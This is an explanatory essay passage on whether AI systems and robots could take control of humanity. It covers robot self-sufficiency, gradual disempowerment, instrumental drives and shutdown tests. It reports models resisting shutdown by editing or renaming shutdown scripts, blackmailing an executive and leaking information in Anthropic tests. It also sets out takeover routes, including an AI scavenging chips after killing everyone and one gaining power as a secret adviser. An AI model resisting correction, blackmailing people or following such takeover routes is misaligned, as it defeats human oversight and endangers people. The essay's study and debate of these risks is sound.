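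If an AI system gained lasting control of humanity by hiring, fooling and threatening people, the system itself would have taken over, so the defender's usual reply does not work here. If the defender applied the conditions only to machines with bodies, the test would not show whether AI systems without bodies pose a threat. The defender would do better to apply the conditions to the AI system together with everyone who works for it. Inclination and power would then still be necessary.

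The independence condition is harder to defend. Needing human helpers is a weakness for a robot, since any of them might stop, but this protects people only if the helpers can find out what they are part of and enough of them then refuse. That protection also depends on whether coerced people could replace robot labour for long enough. An inspector who looked only at robots, their fuel and their off switches would miss this, because the important evidence might be in bank records and employment contracts.

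### Losing control without a revolt

Singer ended his Brookings essay by doubting that *The Terminator* was the right film to worry about. He preferred *The Matrix*, in which people unknowingly live inside a computer simulation. He did not expect that to happen, but thought it a good metaphor for being surrounded by technology that few people understand. He suggested that machines would hardly need to plot a takeover when "we already can't do anything important without them". People could become this dependent on machines without any of the essay's four conditions being met.

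Dependence alone is not a loss of control. A city cannot do without its water pumps, but the pumps don't decide anything, whereas people increasingly use AI systems to make or shape decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could slowly lose influence over the systems that run society as a result, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe even without hostile AI or a sudden leap in capability. In its account, existing incentives would keep driving the process.

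People could lose influence to AI systems without ever having a machine to fight. Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with an AI system because its competitors have done so, and a government department does the same with its analysts. Each decision may be sensible. But workers have influence partly because employers and governments need their work and their taxes. If enough organisations make the same choice, strikes will have little effect, and few officials will understand the systems well enough to overrule them.

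*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a more specific route, in which AI becomes capable enough for widespread use, displaces people from paid jobs, and leaves them unable to afford to live. The paper classes this as an unintentional risk involving many AI systems rather than one. Preventing it would therefore largely mean managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met, which is a job for legislators and welfare offices more than for robot engineers. The last step is the easiest to question, because a society with very productive machines could keep people alive by sharing what the machines produce, though this would not restore people's influence.

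*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human power. That is a lot to assume. A process that takes decades gives people time to object, and mass unemployment would be hard to overlook. But the competition that made each step attractive would also make it expensive to reverse. A bank that rehired its loan officers would have higher costs than rivals that did not. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore calls for international coordination and extensive regulation. Nobody has shown that gradual disempowerment is likely, but it does not require a robot to meet any of the three conditions.

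A defender can again point out, correctly, that this is not a takeover, because nobody resists. But people could still lose control permanently even if the test found no threat in any year, so the defender's point gives them no reason to feel safe.

Dependence also matters if people eventually resist. Imagine a country whose electricity, hospitals and food deliveries rely on AI systems that would take at least a year to replace. The off switch works, but using it would kill thousands of people. A government might tolerate a great deal before using it, so the systems would need much less power to prevail than in a country that could manage without them.

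Singer's independence condition covers how much machines need people but not how much people need machines. If each side needs the other, the outcome of a conflict depends partly on which can hold out longer. To find out, someone would have to keep people out of a city's robot depot and see how long the robots lasted, then switch the robots off and see how long the city could cope.

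## Must robots be able to survive without people?

To survive without people, robots would need four abilities, which they could gain separately: supplying their own energy, repairing themselves, manufacturing replacements, and knowing how to do all this when something unexpected happens. If people sealed off a robot depot, the robots' batteries would go flat within hours unless the robots could recharge them. A motor might fail after a few weeks and a processor after a few years. Eventually, something would break in a way that only an experienced technician knew how to fix.

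Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, writes about "self-sufficient AI". Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, defines this as a population of AI systems, together with their chips, power supplies, factories and robots, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if everybody died at once. The definition depends on what machines actually do as well as what they could do. An AI system able to run a power station would not make the population self-sufficient if people still ran all the power stations.

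### What people do now

Robots have become less dependent on people for energy, at least inside factories. The Walker S2, a humanoid made by the Chinese company UBTECH, carries two batteries. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) reports the company's claim that the robot can go to a charging station and swap one battery in about three minutes while the other keeps it running. A UBTECH post reproduced in Antena 3's *Roboți care construiesc roboți* advertised this as a way to work around the clock. The robot no longer needs anyone to change its battery, but the charging station still needs electricity. People operate the power plants, bring fuel to many of them, and repair the lines after storms.

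Repair is much further behind. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee contrasted a human body, which can work for decades and heal its own cuts, with a prototype robot that might run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. The hands of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, break, and suppliers struggle to maintain quality as volumes rise, according to a report by The Information summarised in Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026). In October 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, admitted that engineers still had to improve the design before Optimus could work for long periods without frequent repairs, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). He hoped to solve the remaining problems by the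 end of 2027.

On September 12, 2026, UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, which it promotes with the slogan "robots making robots". The plant's planned capacity is more than 10,000 humanoids a year, or one every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). UBTECH's wheeled robots unload pallets there and carry materials to the workstations, which is useful but far from building a robot. Dedicated machines, robot arms and human workers still do much of the precision assembly, according to Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*. UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work its humanoids do by themselves, so the slogan is hard to evaluate.

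The factory also depends on other factories. Each robot contains more than 2,000 screws, along with motors, gearboxes, bearings and sensors, and UBTECH gets such parts from China's large electronics and car industries. Tesla has no ready-made supply chain for Optimus. It still has to sort out about 10,000 components and production details, and its supply of rare-earth magnets from China is limited, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

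The chips are probably the hardest parts to replace. Making them starts with mining very pure quartz, which factories turn into silicon wafers. Lithography machines then use light to print circuits on the wafers. Somebody also has to build a data centre for the chips and a power supply. People work at every stage, and in the logging, shipping and cable-laying that these stages rely on. Lee points out that much of this work is scattered. If a machine in a Chilean mine needs a person for 1% of its tasks, that person has to be in Chile.

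Know-how is the least visible of the four. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. People pick up this tacit knowledge by doing the job. Robots with perfect hands would still lack it, just as most people can use their hands well but cannot make a chip.

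### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that a powerful AI would not win anything by killing everyone. With no one to run the grid or make new chips, it would soon stop working, so this would amount to suicide. The group was responding to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second.

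AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, works for about five to seven years. We can use this to calculate roughly how quickly the stock would shrink if nobody made any more. If every chip lasts exactly as long as the estimate and their ages are evenly spread, the same number fail each year. If chips instead fail at random, at a constant rate, the share still working after *t* years is e^(−t/L), where L is the average life.

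| Years without new chips | Fixed life of 5 years | Fixed life of 7 years | Random failure, average 5 years | Random failure, average 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 86% | 82% | 87% |
| 3 | 40% | 57% | 55% | 65% |
| 5 | 0% | 29% | 37% | 49% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 14% | 24% |

On these assumptions, the AI would lose half its chips in two and a half to five years. The loss might be slower at first, because the industry has been growing quickly and most chips are fairly new.

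Power would fail much sooner. Operators have to match electricity supply to demand, and coal and gas plants need regular fuel deliveries. Without people, much of the grid would probably go down within days or weeks, leaving most of the chips intact but without power.

AI Impacts considers four objections and answers each. An AI might work out how to run the whole supply chain, but it would be risking its future on skills it had never practised. It might practise first, but people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. It might enslave or persuade the people who have the skills, but it would need the cooperation of a great many people in many countries. And it might not care whether it survived, but an AI with long-term goals would have to survive to pursue them, while an AI without such goals would have less reason to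 seize the world's resources and kill everyone.

These replies show that killing everyone today would be reckless for almost any AI that wanted to survive. They are weaker as a prediction of what a determined AI would do. One reader commented that the post never approaches the problem as an AI trying to solve it would, and so misses obvious ways to reduce the difficulties.

One way robots could survive without people is by scavenging. Suppose everybody died and left one AI system, as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controlling two crude robots. The robots could take a chip and a panel from the house next door to start a second copy of the AI, then move on to other houses and eventually to the data centres. They could repair each other and build more robots from salvaged parts. Many home solar systems shut down when the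 grid does, but a good electrician could get round that with car batteries and some wire, so the AI presumably could too. Solar panels can last thirty years, so the AI would have decades to learn to make chips. It could use simpler methods than today's factories do, such as drawing circuits with an electron beam, which is too slow to compete commercially but needs less complicated machinery.

An AI that scavenged chips could make the supply last longer by not running them all at once. If it used a tenth of them at a time, and the rest did not deteriorate in storage, a stock that would have lasted five to seven years could last fifty to seventy. The collapse of the grid would not affect the AI much, since it would never have been connected to it.

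However, the story depends on two large assumptions. The AI has to fit on one chip, or at least on hardware that a solar panel can power, but today's most capable models run in data centres. Its robots also have to be good enough to open buildings, strip wiring and repair one another's hands, and Tesla's engineers have not built such robots even with the help of an entire industry. If either assumption fails, AI Impacts is right. If both hold, an AI could kill everyone before it had an industry of its own, then build one from a small starter kit, given enough time.

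### Cotra and Lee on when it might happen

Cotra thinks that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Most of the gap between them comes from their different answers to four practical questions.

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their brains, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars, and AI models are improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it. Dancing looks impressive in a robot but is comparatively easy. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers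 may not have the sensors to record what human touch involves, so robots cannot learn it from data. Others reply that a robot could use different sensors, much as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that see less well than eyes.

Recent evidence gives each side a little support. GPT-6 Astra's success at controlling robot arms suggests that robots' software is catching up, but the broken hands at Tesla suggest that their hardware is not. Lee also concedes that good hands may matter less than they seem to. If robots were cheap and reliable but clumsy, people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

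Lee considers repair costs more important than dexterity. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out will never pay for itself. In about 2020 he visited a university where small wheeled robots made by Starship were delivering lunches, and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later Starship is much bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects the reasons were the work of making them reliable, the human labour of maintaining them, and thin profit margins. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but the remaining 1% took far longer than people expected.

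These examples justify some caution about any ten-year forecast for machines. Starship is the weaker example because little is lost when people deliver food instead of robots, and a company with more to gain might have moved faster. Waymo is harder for Cotra to dismiss because it had plenty of money and a huge market, and it still took many years to automate one task.

Cotra describes two ways AI systems could acquire tacit knowledge. First, companies will train them to do the jobs of skilled chip workers because doing so is profitable, and the systems will pick up the knowledge in the process. Second, AI systems may become good at learning unfamiliar work by reading the manual, doing the work badly and trying again. Both could happen, but the second would be dangerous to rely on after everyone was dead, because no people would be left to keep the power running while a chip plant spent a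 year learning from its mistakes.

The last disagreement is about the incentive to automate chip plants. Lee is not sure that replacing a plant's staff would be hugely profitable, since the owner would mainly save their wages and the chipmaking machines might not run any faster. Cotra answers that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, cannot expand fast enough to meet demand from AI companies, and Collier adds that American efforts to build chip plants keep running short of trained people. If a shortage of workers limits the number of plants, automating their work would be worth far more than the wages saved. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable but suspects that the shortage is of expertise rather than manual labor.

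Lee expects people to stay involved for a long time for economic reasons. For most tasks, a cheap robot bolted to the floor and a person who brings it parts will be more economical than a humanoid that fetches them itself. Companies would automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest. That is a good reason to expect the last few per cent to be automated late, and self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense requires full automation.

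### What the production figures show

Lee and Cotra agree that people should watch how many humanoid robots companies make, and the number is rising fast. The consultancy Omdia estimates that companies shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025 (Xinhua, *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*, 2026). According to the research firm Counterpoint, they shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter (IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台*, 2026).

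Counts of humanoid robot shipments are uncertain. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a count of about 19,100 from another firm, Smart Analytics Global. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 from China alone.

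The size of the robots may explain some of the difference. According to Gasgoo, UBTECH reported selling 16,123 humanoids in that half-year, but only 921 were full-size. Counterpoint cannot have counted all 16,123, because Agibot and Unitree accounted for about 16,700 of the 22,000 it counted. Small humanoids may be suitable for teaching and entertainment, but they will not replace many miners.

Most of the new robots do not work in the industries that keep AI running. Counterpoint attributes the recent growth mainly to service work, such as guiding visitors round theme parks and greeting people at reception desks, while factories and warehouses are still mostly testing whether humanoids are worth using. Lambert reports that Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week by August 2026, up from a few dozen in the spring, but used most of them for testing and collecting data. The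 robots working in its factories did specific programmed tasks under supervision. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla started its high-volume production line in October but did not publish how many robots it had made. Musk is aiming for 20,000 a week by the end of 2027.

A simple extrapolation shows why Cotra takes the trend seriously. If companies shipped 50,000 humanoids in 2026, as Counterpoint expected, and annual shipments then doubled every year, they would have shipped a total of about 102 million by the end of 2036. That is the lower end of the 100 million to a billion robots Lee has in mind when he talks about replacing human labour. Smart Analytics Global expects slower growth, from about 60,000 in 2026 to half a million in 2030, or roughly 70% a year. At that rate the total would pass 100 million in 2039.

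But independence also depends on how much human maintenance the robots need. If each of those 100 million robots needed an hour of a human technician's time every week, together they would require 2.5 million full-time technicians. Lee's elbow motor could therefore delay independence even if production grew as Cotra imagines. Production figures would be a much better guide if companies also published how long their robots run between repairs and who repairs them.

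### Does a takeover require independence?

Machines that control people may not need to be able to survive without them, as Singer's blackmail example suggested. Slave owners depended on their slaves' labour and still harmed them.

Cotra accepts this. She regards self-sufficiency as a late milestone and suggests weaker ones, based on how many people an AI population would still need and how skilled they would have to be. She guesses that it needs tens of millions of people today. She and Lee discussed a future in which most of the remaining workers have no special training. They would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything themselves, though he hopes people would refuse to put up with it.

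The more human workers an AI needs, the harder they are to control. Tens of millions of workers spread across mines, ports and power stations on every continent could defeat an AI by staying at home, because no one could guard them all, whereas a few thousand could be kept in a handful of guarded towns. Cotra worries most about the stage when a few thousand are enough, because an AI could then rely on people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. Lee doubts that the number could fall that low while robots still needed any help, because the remaining 1% of tasks would be scattered around the world. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people. If he is right, AI's dependence on human workers will protect people for longer than Cotra expects, but tens of millions is still a small share of humanity, and governments have commanded larger populations.

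Alexey Turchin, who studies risks to humanity's survival, describes three outcomes in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, and only one requires robots that can survive without people. To rule a world without people, an AI needs robots that can run everything for it. An AI can rule without such robots if it enslaves people, and it can kill everyone without them if it does not mind being destroyed.

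Turchin also sketches how an AI might become independent without superhuman intelligence or microscopic self-copying machines. It would gain power in one country, perhaps as the secret adviser to a human leader. It would then use that country's resources to build robots that build more robots, and attack the rest of the world only when it no longer needed people. He guesses that this construction might take about a year, with chip plants as the main difficulty. That seems far too fast. Tesla had a factory, a workforce and suppliers, yet it needed about five months to get from its last cars on the Fremont line to its first production-quality robots. He also says that the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the present world economy, which would be hard to hide. The first step, gaining power in one country, is more plausible than the timetable and requires no robots, since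 a government can order people to work.

The clearest counterexample is an AI that is indifferent to its own survival. AI Impacts argues that dependence on people would deter an AI from killing them, but this deters only an AI that wants to go on existing and understands that it needs people. Singer counted a survival instinct as a danger, but here it protects people. Without that instinct, an AI that depends on people could still kill everyone, and would stop working only afterwards. Somebody might give an AI a destructive order without considering what would happen next, or an AI might wrongly believe that it could manage alone. AI Impacts is probably right that an AI without long-term goals has less reason to kill everyone, but it could still have some, and AI Impacts itself points out that some people commit murder-suicide.

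Machines therefore do not need to be independent of people to take over. If they kill everyone and then last indefinitely, they must become independent at some point, though the scavenging story suggests that this could happen after the killing. To keep lasting control over living people, machines need only a secure supply of labour, either from robots or from people who cannot or will not refuse.

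Lee estimates a chance of under 10% that machines will be able to keep going without people within twenty years. Even if he is right, the chance of a takeover in that period could still be higher, because an AI could govern people who work for it.

### Keeping robots dependent on purpose

Dependence on people could still be a useful safeguard, even though a takeover does not strictly require independence. An AI that needs millions of willing workers has more to lose by attacking people, and more people can notice what it is doing and refuse to help. A government could try to preserve this dependence, for example by requiring human crews at power stations or banning robots from repairing other robots without a person's approval.

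A rule requiring human staff could apply to power or to chip production, which have opposite strengths. Cutting the power stops machines within hours, or when their batteries run down, but electricity comes from a huge number of places, including rooftops. Only a few companies control each step in the production of advanced chips, so a small group of governments could insist on human staff there. But existing chips would keep working for years after those staff walked out. A sensible policy would probably use both, because a single government could enforce the rule about power and the rule about chips would be harder to evade.

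Nobody is currently responsible for keeping robots dependent on people overall. Tesla decides how often Optimus needs a mechanic, UBTECH decides whether its robots change their own batteries, and electricity companies decide how many people to employ. Each has good reasons to reduce the human labour involved. For example, the ability to change its own battery is a selling point for a robot. UBTECH could have required a worker to press a button before each change, but customers would then have had to pay for someone to be there all night.

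In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects this pressure to be strongest in the industries that matter most for producing AI. She predicts that once AI systems can handle their own production, AI companies, chip plants and the firms that equip them will race to automate. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would hold the AI industry back by more than a couple of years after that. If suppliers moved too slowly, AI companies could do the work themselves.

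Tesla combines many of these steps for ordinary business reasons. It makes robots, refines lithium, produces battery cells, assembles large batteries for power grids and is building a chip plant in Austin, where it expects to start setting up equipment in 2027, according to a shareholder update reproduced by ETV Bharat. People still do much of the work, and nothing suggests that Tesla wants its robots to survive without them. But if it succeeds in putting Optimus to work in all of these places to cut costs, they will need much less human labour.

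This also weakens one of AI Impacts' more persuasive replies, that an AI secretly practising chipmaking would attract attention. It would if people made all the chips, but not if companies were paying AI systems to make them, because the practice would be part of the job. Cotra expects a period in which AI systems do most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and no one can tell whether the remaining people are essential. To reduce the uncertainty, she would like someone to map the whole chain that supports AI, from mines to power stations, and track how many people it needs each year.

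Such a count would be useful even if Lee is right that people will keep the last 1% of the work for decades. Their presence protects humanity only if they could stop the machines by leaving and others could not easily replace them. An engineer who knows why a lithography machine keeps failing may well have this leverage, but a worker who carries boxes to a robot does not. Unfortunately, the engineer's job is also the one a chip company would pay the most to automate. A government that wanted to keep such people in their jobs would spend the least by starting now, while companies still have to employ them.

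## Does an inclination to harm have to be built in?

Paying engineers to do work that robots could do makes sense only if the robots might one day act against people. Many people assume that robots would do so only if somebody gave them hostility or a survival instinct, as Singer's first condition suggests. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces a version of this view to a 2015 interview with Facebook's artificial intelligence expert. On this view, an AI has no reason to resist a shutdown unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself. If so, inclination is the easiest of the three conditions to prevent, because engineers only have to leave the instinct out.

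Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, disagrees. He considers Hollywood's spontaneously evil machines silly, but his Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* describes a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch or attack anyone who might interfere. Nobody designed it to preserve itself. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, which the robot pursues because it helps to reach another goal.

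Such a robot would be indifferent to people rather than hostile, and could harm them the way a farmer kills mice when ploughing a field. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that in nearly all scientifically informed accounts of superintelligence, the danger comes from this indifference and not from an uprising of malevolent robots.

### The chess robot

In a 2008 talk, the American AI researcher Steve Omohundro illustrated the argument with a chess-playing robot (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever kind of software it runs on. Suppose the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible, and a roboticist tries to unplug it. The robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if it is unplugged. If resisting has even a 10% chance of success, it yields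 100 more wins on average, whereas giving in yields none.

More generally, a robot of this kind resists when

q × V > c

Here q is the chance that resisting works, V is what the robot would still achieve if it stayed on, and c is what it would lose by resisting. V and c are both measured by the robot's own goal. An open-ended goal, such as winning chess games, makes V large. Once a robot has finished a limited task, V falls to zero and the robot no longer has a reason to resist.

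Harm to people counts against a robot's plan only if the robot's goal penalizes it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) points out that a simple chess goal gives no negative weight to murder. If a robot with that goal expected its roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it would have a reason to stop him permanently. It would also have reasons to rob banks to pay for chess tutors, break into computers for processing power, copy itself, and resist anyone who wanted it to play checkers as well. The money and copies would also make it less dependent on its owner and harder to overpower. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that a system acts on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

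In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that the logic is simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to his friends. Some listeners at his lectures stood up and screamed objections to it. He admits exceptions, such as a robot whose goal is to turn itself off, but thinks they are irrelevant to most real systems.

Omohundro also applies the argument to companies, committees, insect hives and bacteria. The comparison with companies is useful, but it makes the conclusion less frightening, because it shows that a drive can be real and still seldom lead to violence. Companies do try to stay in business and acquire money, but most of them close when a court orders it, because the court is more powerful and the people who run them also care about other things. Omohundro wants robots to be restrained in a similar way, by their own cooperative goals and by laws.

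### Whether real machines resemble it

Sceptics reply that the chess robot is very unusual because it has a single goal, never abandons it, and evaluates everything by it. Chess programs in actual use search through board positions, which contain no information about whether the machine could be unplugged. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, objects to Omohundro's picture of today's AI systems as goal-seekers for which the end always justifies the means.

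Omohundro used the expected utility theorem, a result from economics, to argue that ordinary software could become a relentless maximiser. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will go round in circles, wasting time and energy, and other people can exploit him. Omohundro argued that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies until it behaved as if it were maximising a single measure of value.

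But consistent preferences can be about anything. A robot that always preferred whatever the person at the switch wanted would be consistent. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a robot will protect itself unless we also assume that its preferences are about something like winning chess games far into the future. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the arguments for drives such as self-protection intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and they analysed a formal model instead. We can use a model to work out what follows from having a certain kind of goal, but we need experiments to find out whether a trained robot has such a goal.

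Peter J. Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, objects to using the word "survival" for an AI that alters a shutdown script. In Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, a Romanian account of his argument, he compares such an AI with a rabbit running from a fox. The rabbit uses the food it absorbs to rebuild its body constantly, replacing even the lining of its gut every few days. It would die if this work stopped, whereas a computer program can sit on a disk for a year and then run again. Marshall also notes that nobody panics when a robot vacuum cleaner keeps itself going by returning to its charger, because its designers built that behaviour in.

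Marshall is probably right that an AI model does not have a stake in staying alive the way a rabbit does. But the chess robot resists being turned off even without such a stake, because it has to stay on to keep playing chess.

Bengio and colleagues also describe several ways developers could end up with a self-protective machine without asking for one. A developer might specify the goal badly, for example by rewarding a delivery robot for speed and forgetting about pedestrians. Or the developer might specify the right goal, but the robot might learn a different one that produced the same behaviour in training. If everyone who gave orders during training wore a badge, the robot could have learned to obey anyone wearing a badge. Models that learn from human writing may also pick up human habits, and Bengio and colleagues warn that even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could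 be dangerous in a machine with superhuman abilities.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a machine that takes control of its own rewards would be inclined to resist people. Omohundro had considered a chess robot whose goal was to increase the number in its win counter, and compared it to a rat that presses a lever for pleasure and stops eating. According to Bengio and colleagues, such a machine would still have to keep anyone from switching it off or correcting the counter, even if it gave up chess altogether and seemed harmless.

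These arguments make an unintended inclination to harm plausible, especially in robots trained to finish long jobs despite obstacles. They don't show how common it would be or how hard to prevent.

### Tests in which models resisted a shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that several leading language models sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, as BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* recounts. Resistance can also be milder. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts pleading, bargaining, stalling and asking for a backup copy as resistance, but treats a model that helps with the handover and says goodbye as having accepted the decision.

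Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* extended the test to a physical robot. A language model controlled a robot dog, using its camera and sending it movement commands, with the task of patrolling a room. The room contained a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", which would shut the robot down on its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it tried to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials. One way it did this was by changing the relevant code. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common in the simulation but did not eliminate it.

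The lower figure for the real dog comes from only ten trials, and a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% would fit it by the usual 95% standard. It therefore does not show that a physical body made the model more obedient. The dog also did not defend itself physically. The button worked through software that the model could edit, so the test provides little evidence about a switch that cuts the battery.

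A robot can resist being shut down even if no one programmed it to preserve itself. Palisade asked a robot to patrol, and it sometimes interfered with its own off switch. The reason is unclear, because the model could have been trying to finish the patrol, to stay on for its own sake, or to solve what it took to be a puzzle.

A Google DeepMind team investigated what caused the result in Palisade's earlier software test. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, the team gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of easy maths problems. The third time the model asked for a problem, a message warned that asking for another would shut it down. The model had not yet submitted its answers, so triggering the shutdown meant failing the maths task. The team ran each version of the test 1,000 times and measured how often the model went straight ahead and triggered the shutdown.

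| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown warning in the middle of the task | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates the problem, because the team counted any other action as non-compliance, including submitting the answers early or reading a file. But even when told in advance to comply, the model sometimes did something more serious, such as trying to rename the shutdown script or remove the computer's permission to run it.

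The DeepMind team concluded that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs each once the instructions were clear. A model with a strong survival instinct should have resisted most when it learned that it was about to be wiped, but Gemini did not resist at all. The chess-robot formula also predicts the last row of the table, since shutdown cannot interfere with a task the model has already finished. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against a survival instinct than against instrumental goals.

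Gemini may also not have believed the warning. Its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in a third of its failures to comply in the original test, and in 89% of its failures after an advance instruction. A member of the team compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Most players would look for a way to take the key without ending the game.

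Clear instructions do not completely solve the problem. When Palisade clarified its instructions, some models still resisted shutdown, and the DeepMind team confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than DeepMind's. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would matter if companies were switching off millions of robots. The DeepMind team also warns that resistance could reappear in a modified version of the test.

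Readers of the post argued about whether the result was reassuring. One said that people could stop each bad behaviour with an explicit instruction, but would never think of them all. For example, a model told to allow a shutdown might still do something else its user did not want, such as reporting the user to the government. A defender of the post replied that a goal people supply in words is much safer than one the model carries from job to job, because people can also supply limits and give them priority. The first reader disagreed, arguing that a model that concluded in every job that staying on was useful would behave much like one that had a permanent goal of staying on.

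For robots, the first reader has the stronger argument, because a robot nearly always has a job to do. The defender is right that a goal that ends with the job is easier to correct. But giving a robot such a goal depends on owners writing careful instructions, and someone who has just bought a robot to clean a warehouse will probably just tell it to clean the warehouse.

The results of tests by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are harder to explain by unclear instructions. Anthropic set the tests in a fictional company and gave models evidence that a newer system was about to replace them, along with a way to blackmail the executive responsible. According to a passage from Anthropic's report that one reader quoted beneath the DeepMind post, most of the models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the replacement had the same priorities. Some reasoned that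 their shutdown must be bad because they had served the company well. Others treated the description of the new system as unreliable, or made up a rule that permitted self-preservation. Anthropic could not tell how much of this behaviour came from a desire to survive and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

The results also varied widely between models. In another Anthropic test, which gave models an opportunity to leak information, Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 4% of the time and GPT-4o 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models did so 99% or 100% of the time, according to Lawfare. All of these models are more than a year old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. But if two models from the same company can differ this much, the inclination depends heavily on details of training, and a developer whose model behaves well cannot assume that the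 next one will.

### How the Three Laws go wrong

Asimov's laws of robotics can require a robot to resist being shut down, even though they rank self-preservation below obedience. The First Law, which outranks obedience, forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. A nursing robot that believed its patient would suffer without it would therefore have to ignore an order to shut down. In Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that manage the world economy likewise conclude that humanity would suffer without them, and they quietly ruin the careers of people who oppose them. By the end they control humanity's future, without having broken the laws or felt any hostility.

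Removing the inaction clause does not help much. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots keep dragging scientists away from radiation that is harmless in small doses, so the company builds some robots without the clause. Susan Calvin, Asimov's robot psychologist, explains that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, so letting go would not count as causing harm. The robot could then decide not to catch it.

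The laws can also cancel each other out. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury casually order a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. Speedy was expensive, so its makers gave it an unusually strong Third Law. It circles the pool at the distance where the pull of the order equals the push of the danger. The men will die without the selenium, but Speedy does not know that. One of them walks out into the deadly heat so that the First Law will override the other two and Speedy will come to save him, which it does.

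In other stories, the robots' behaviour depends on how they define a word. The mind-reading robot in "Liar!" (1941) counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells everyone what they want to hear. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robots of one planet recognise only people with the local accent as human, so they can kill a foreigner without breaking any rule.

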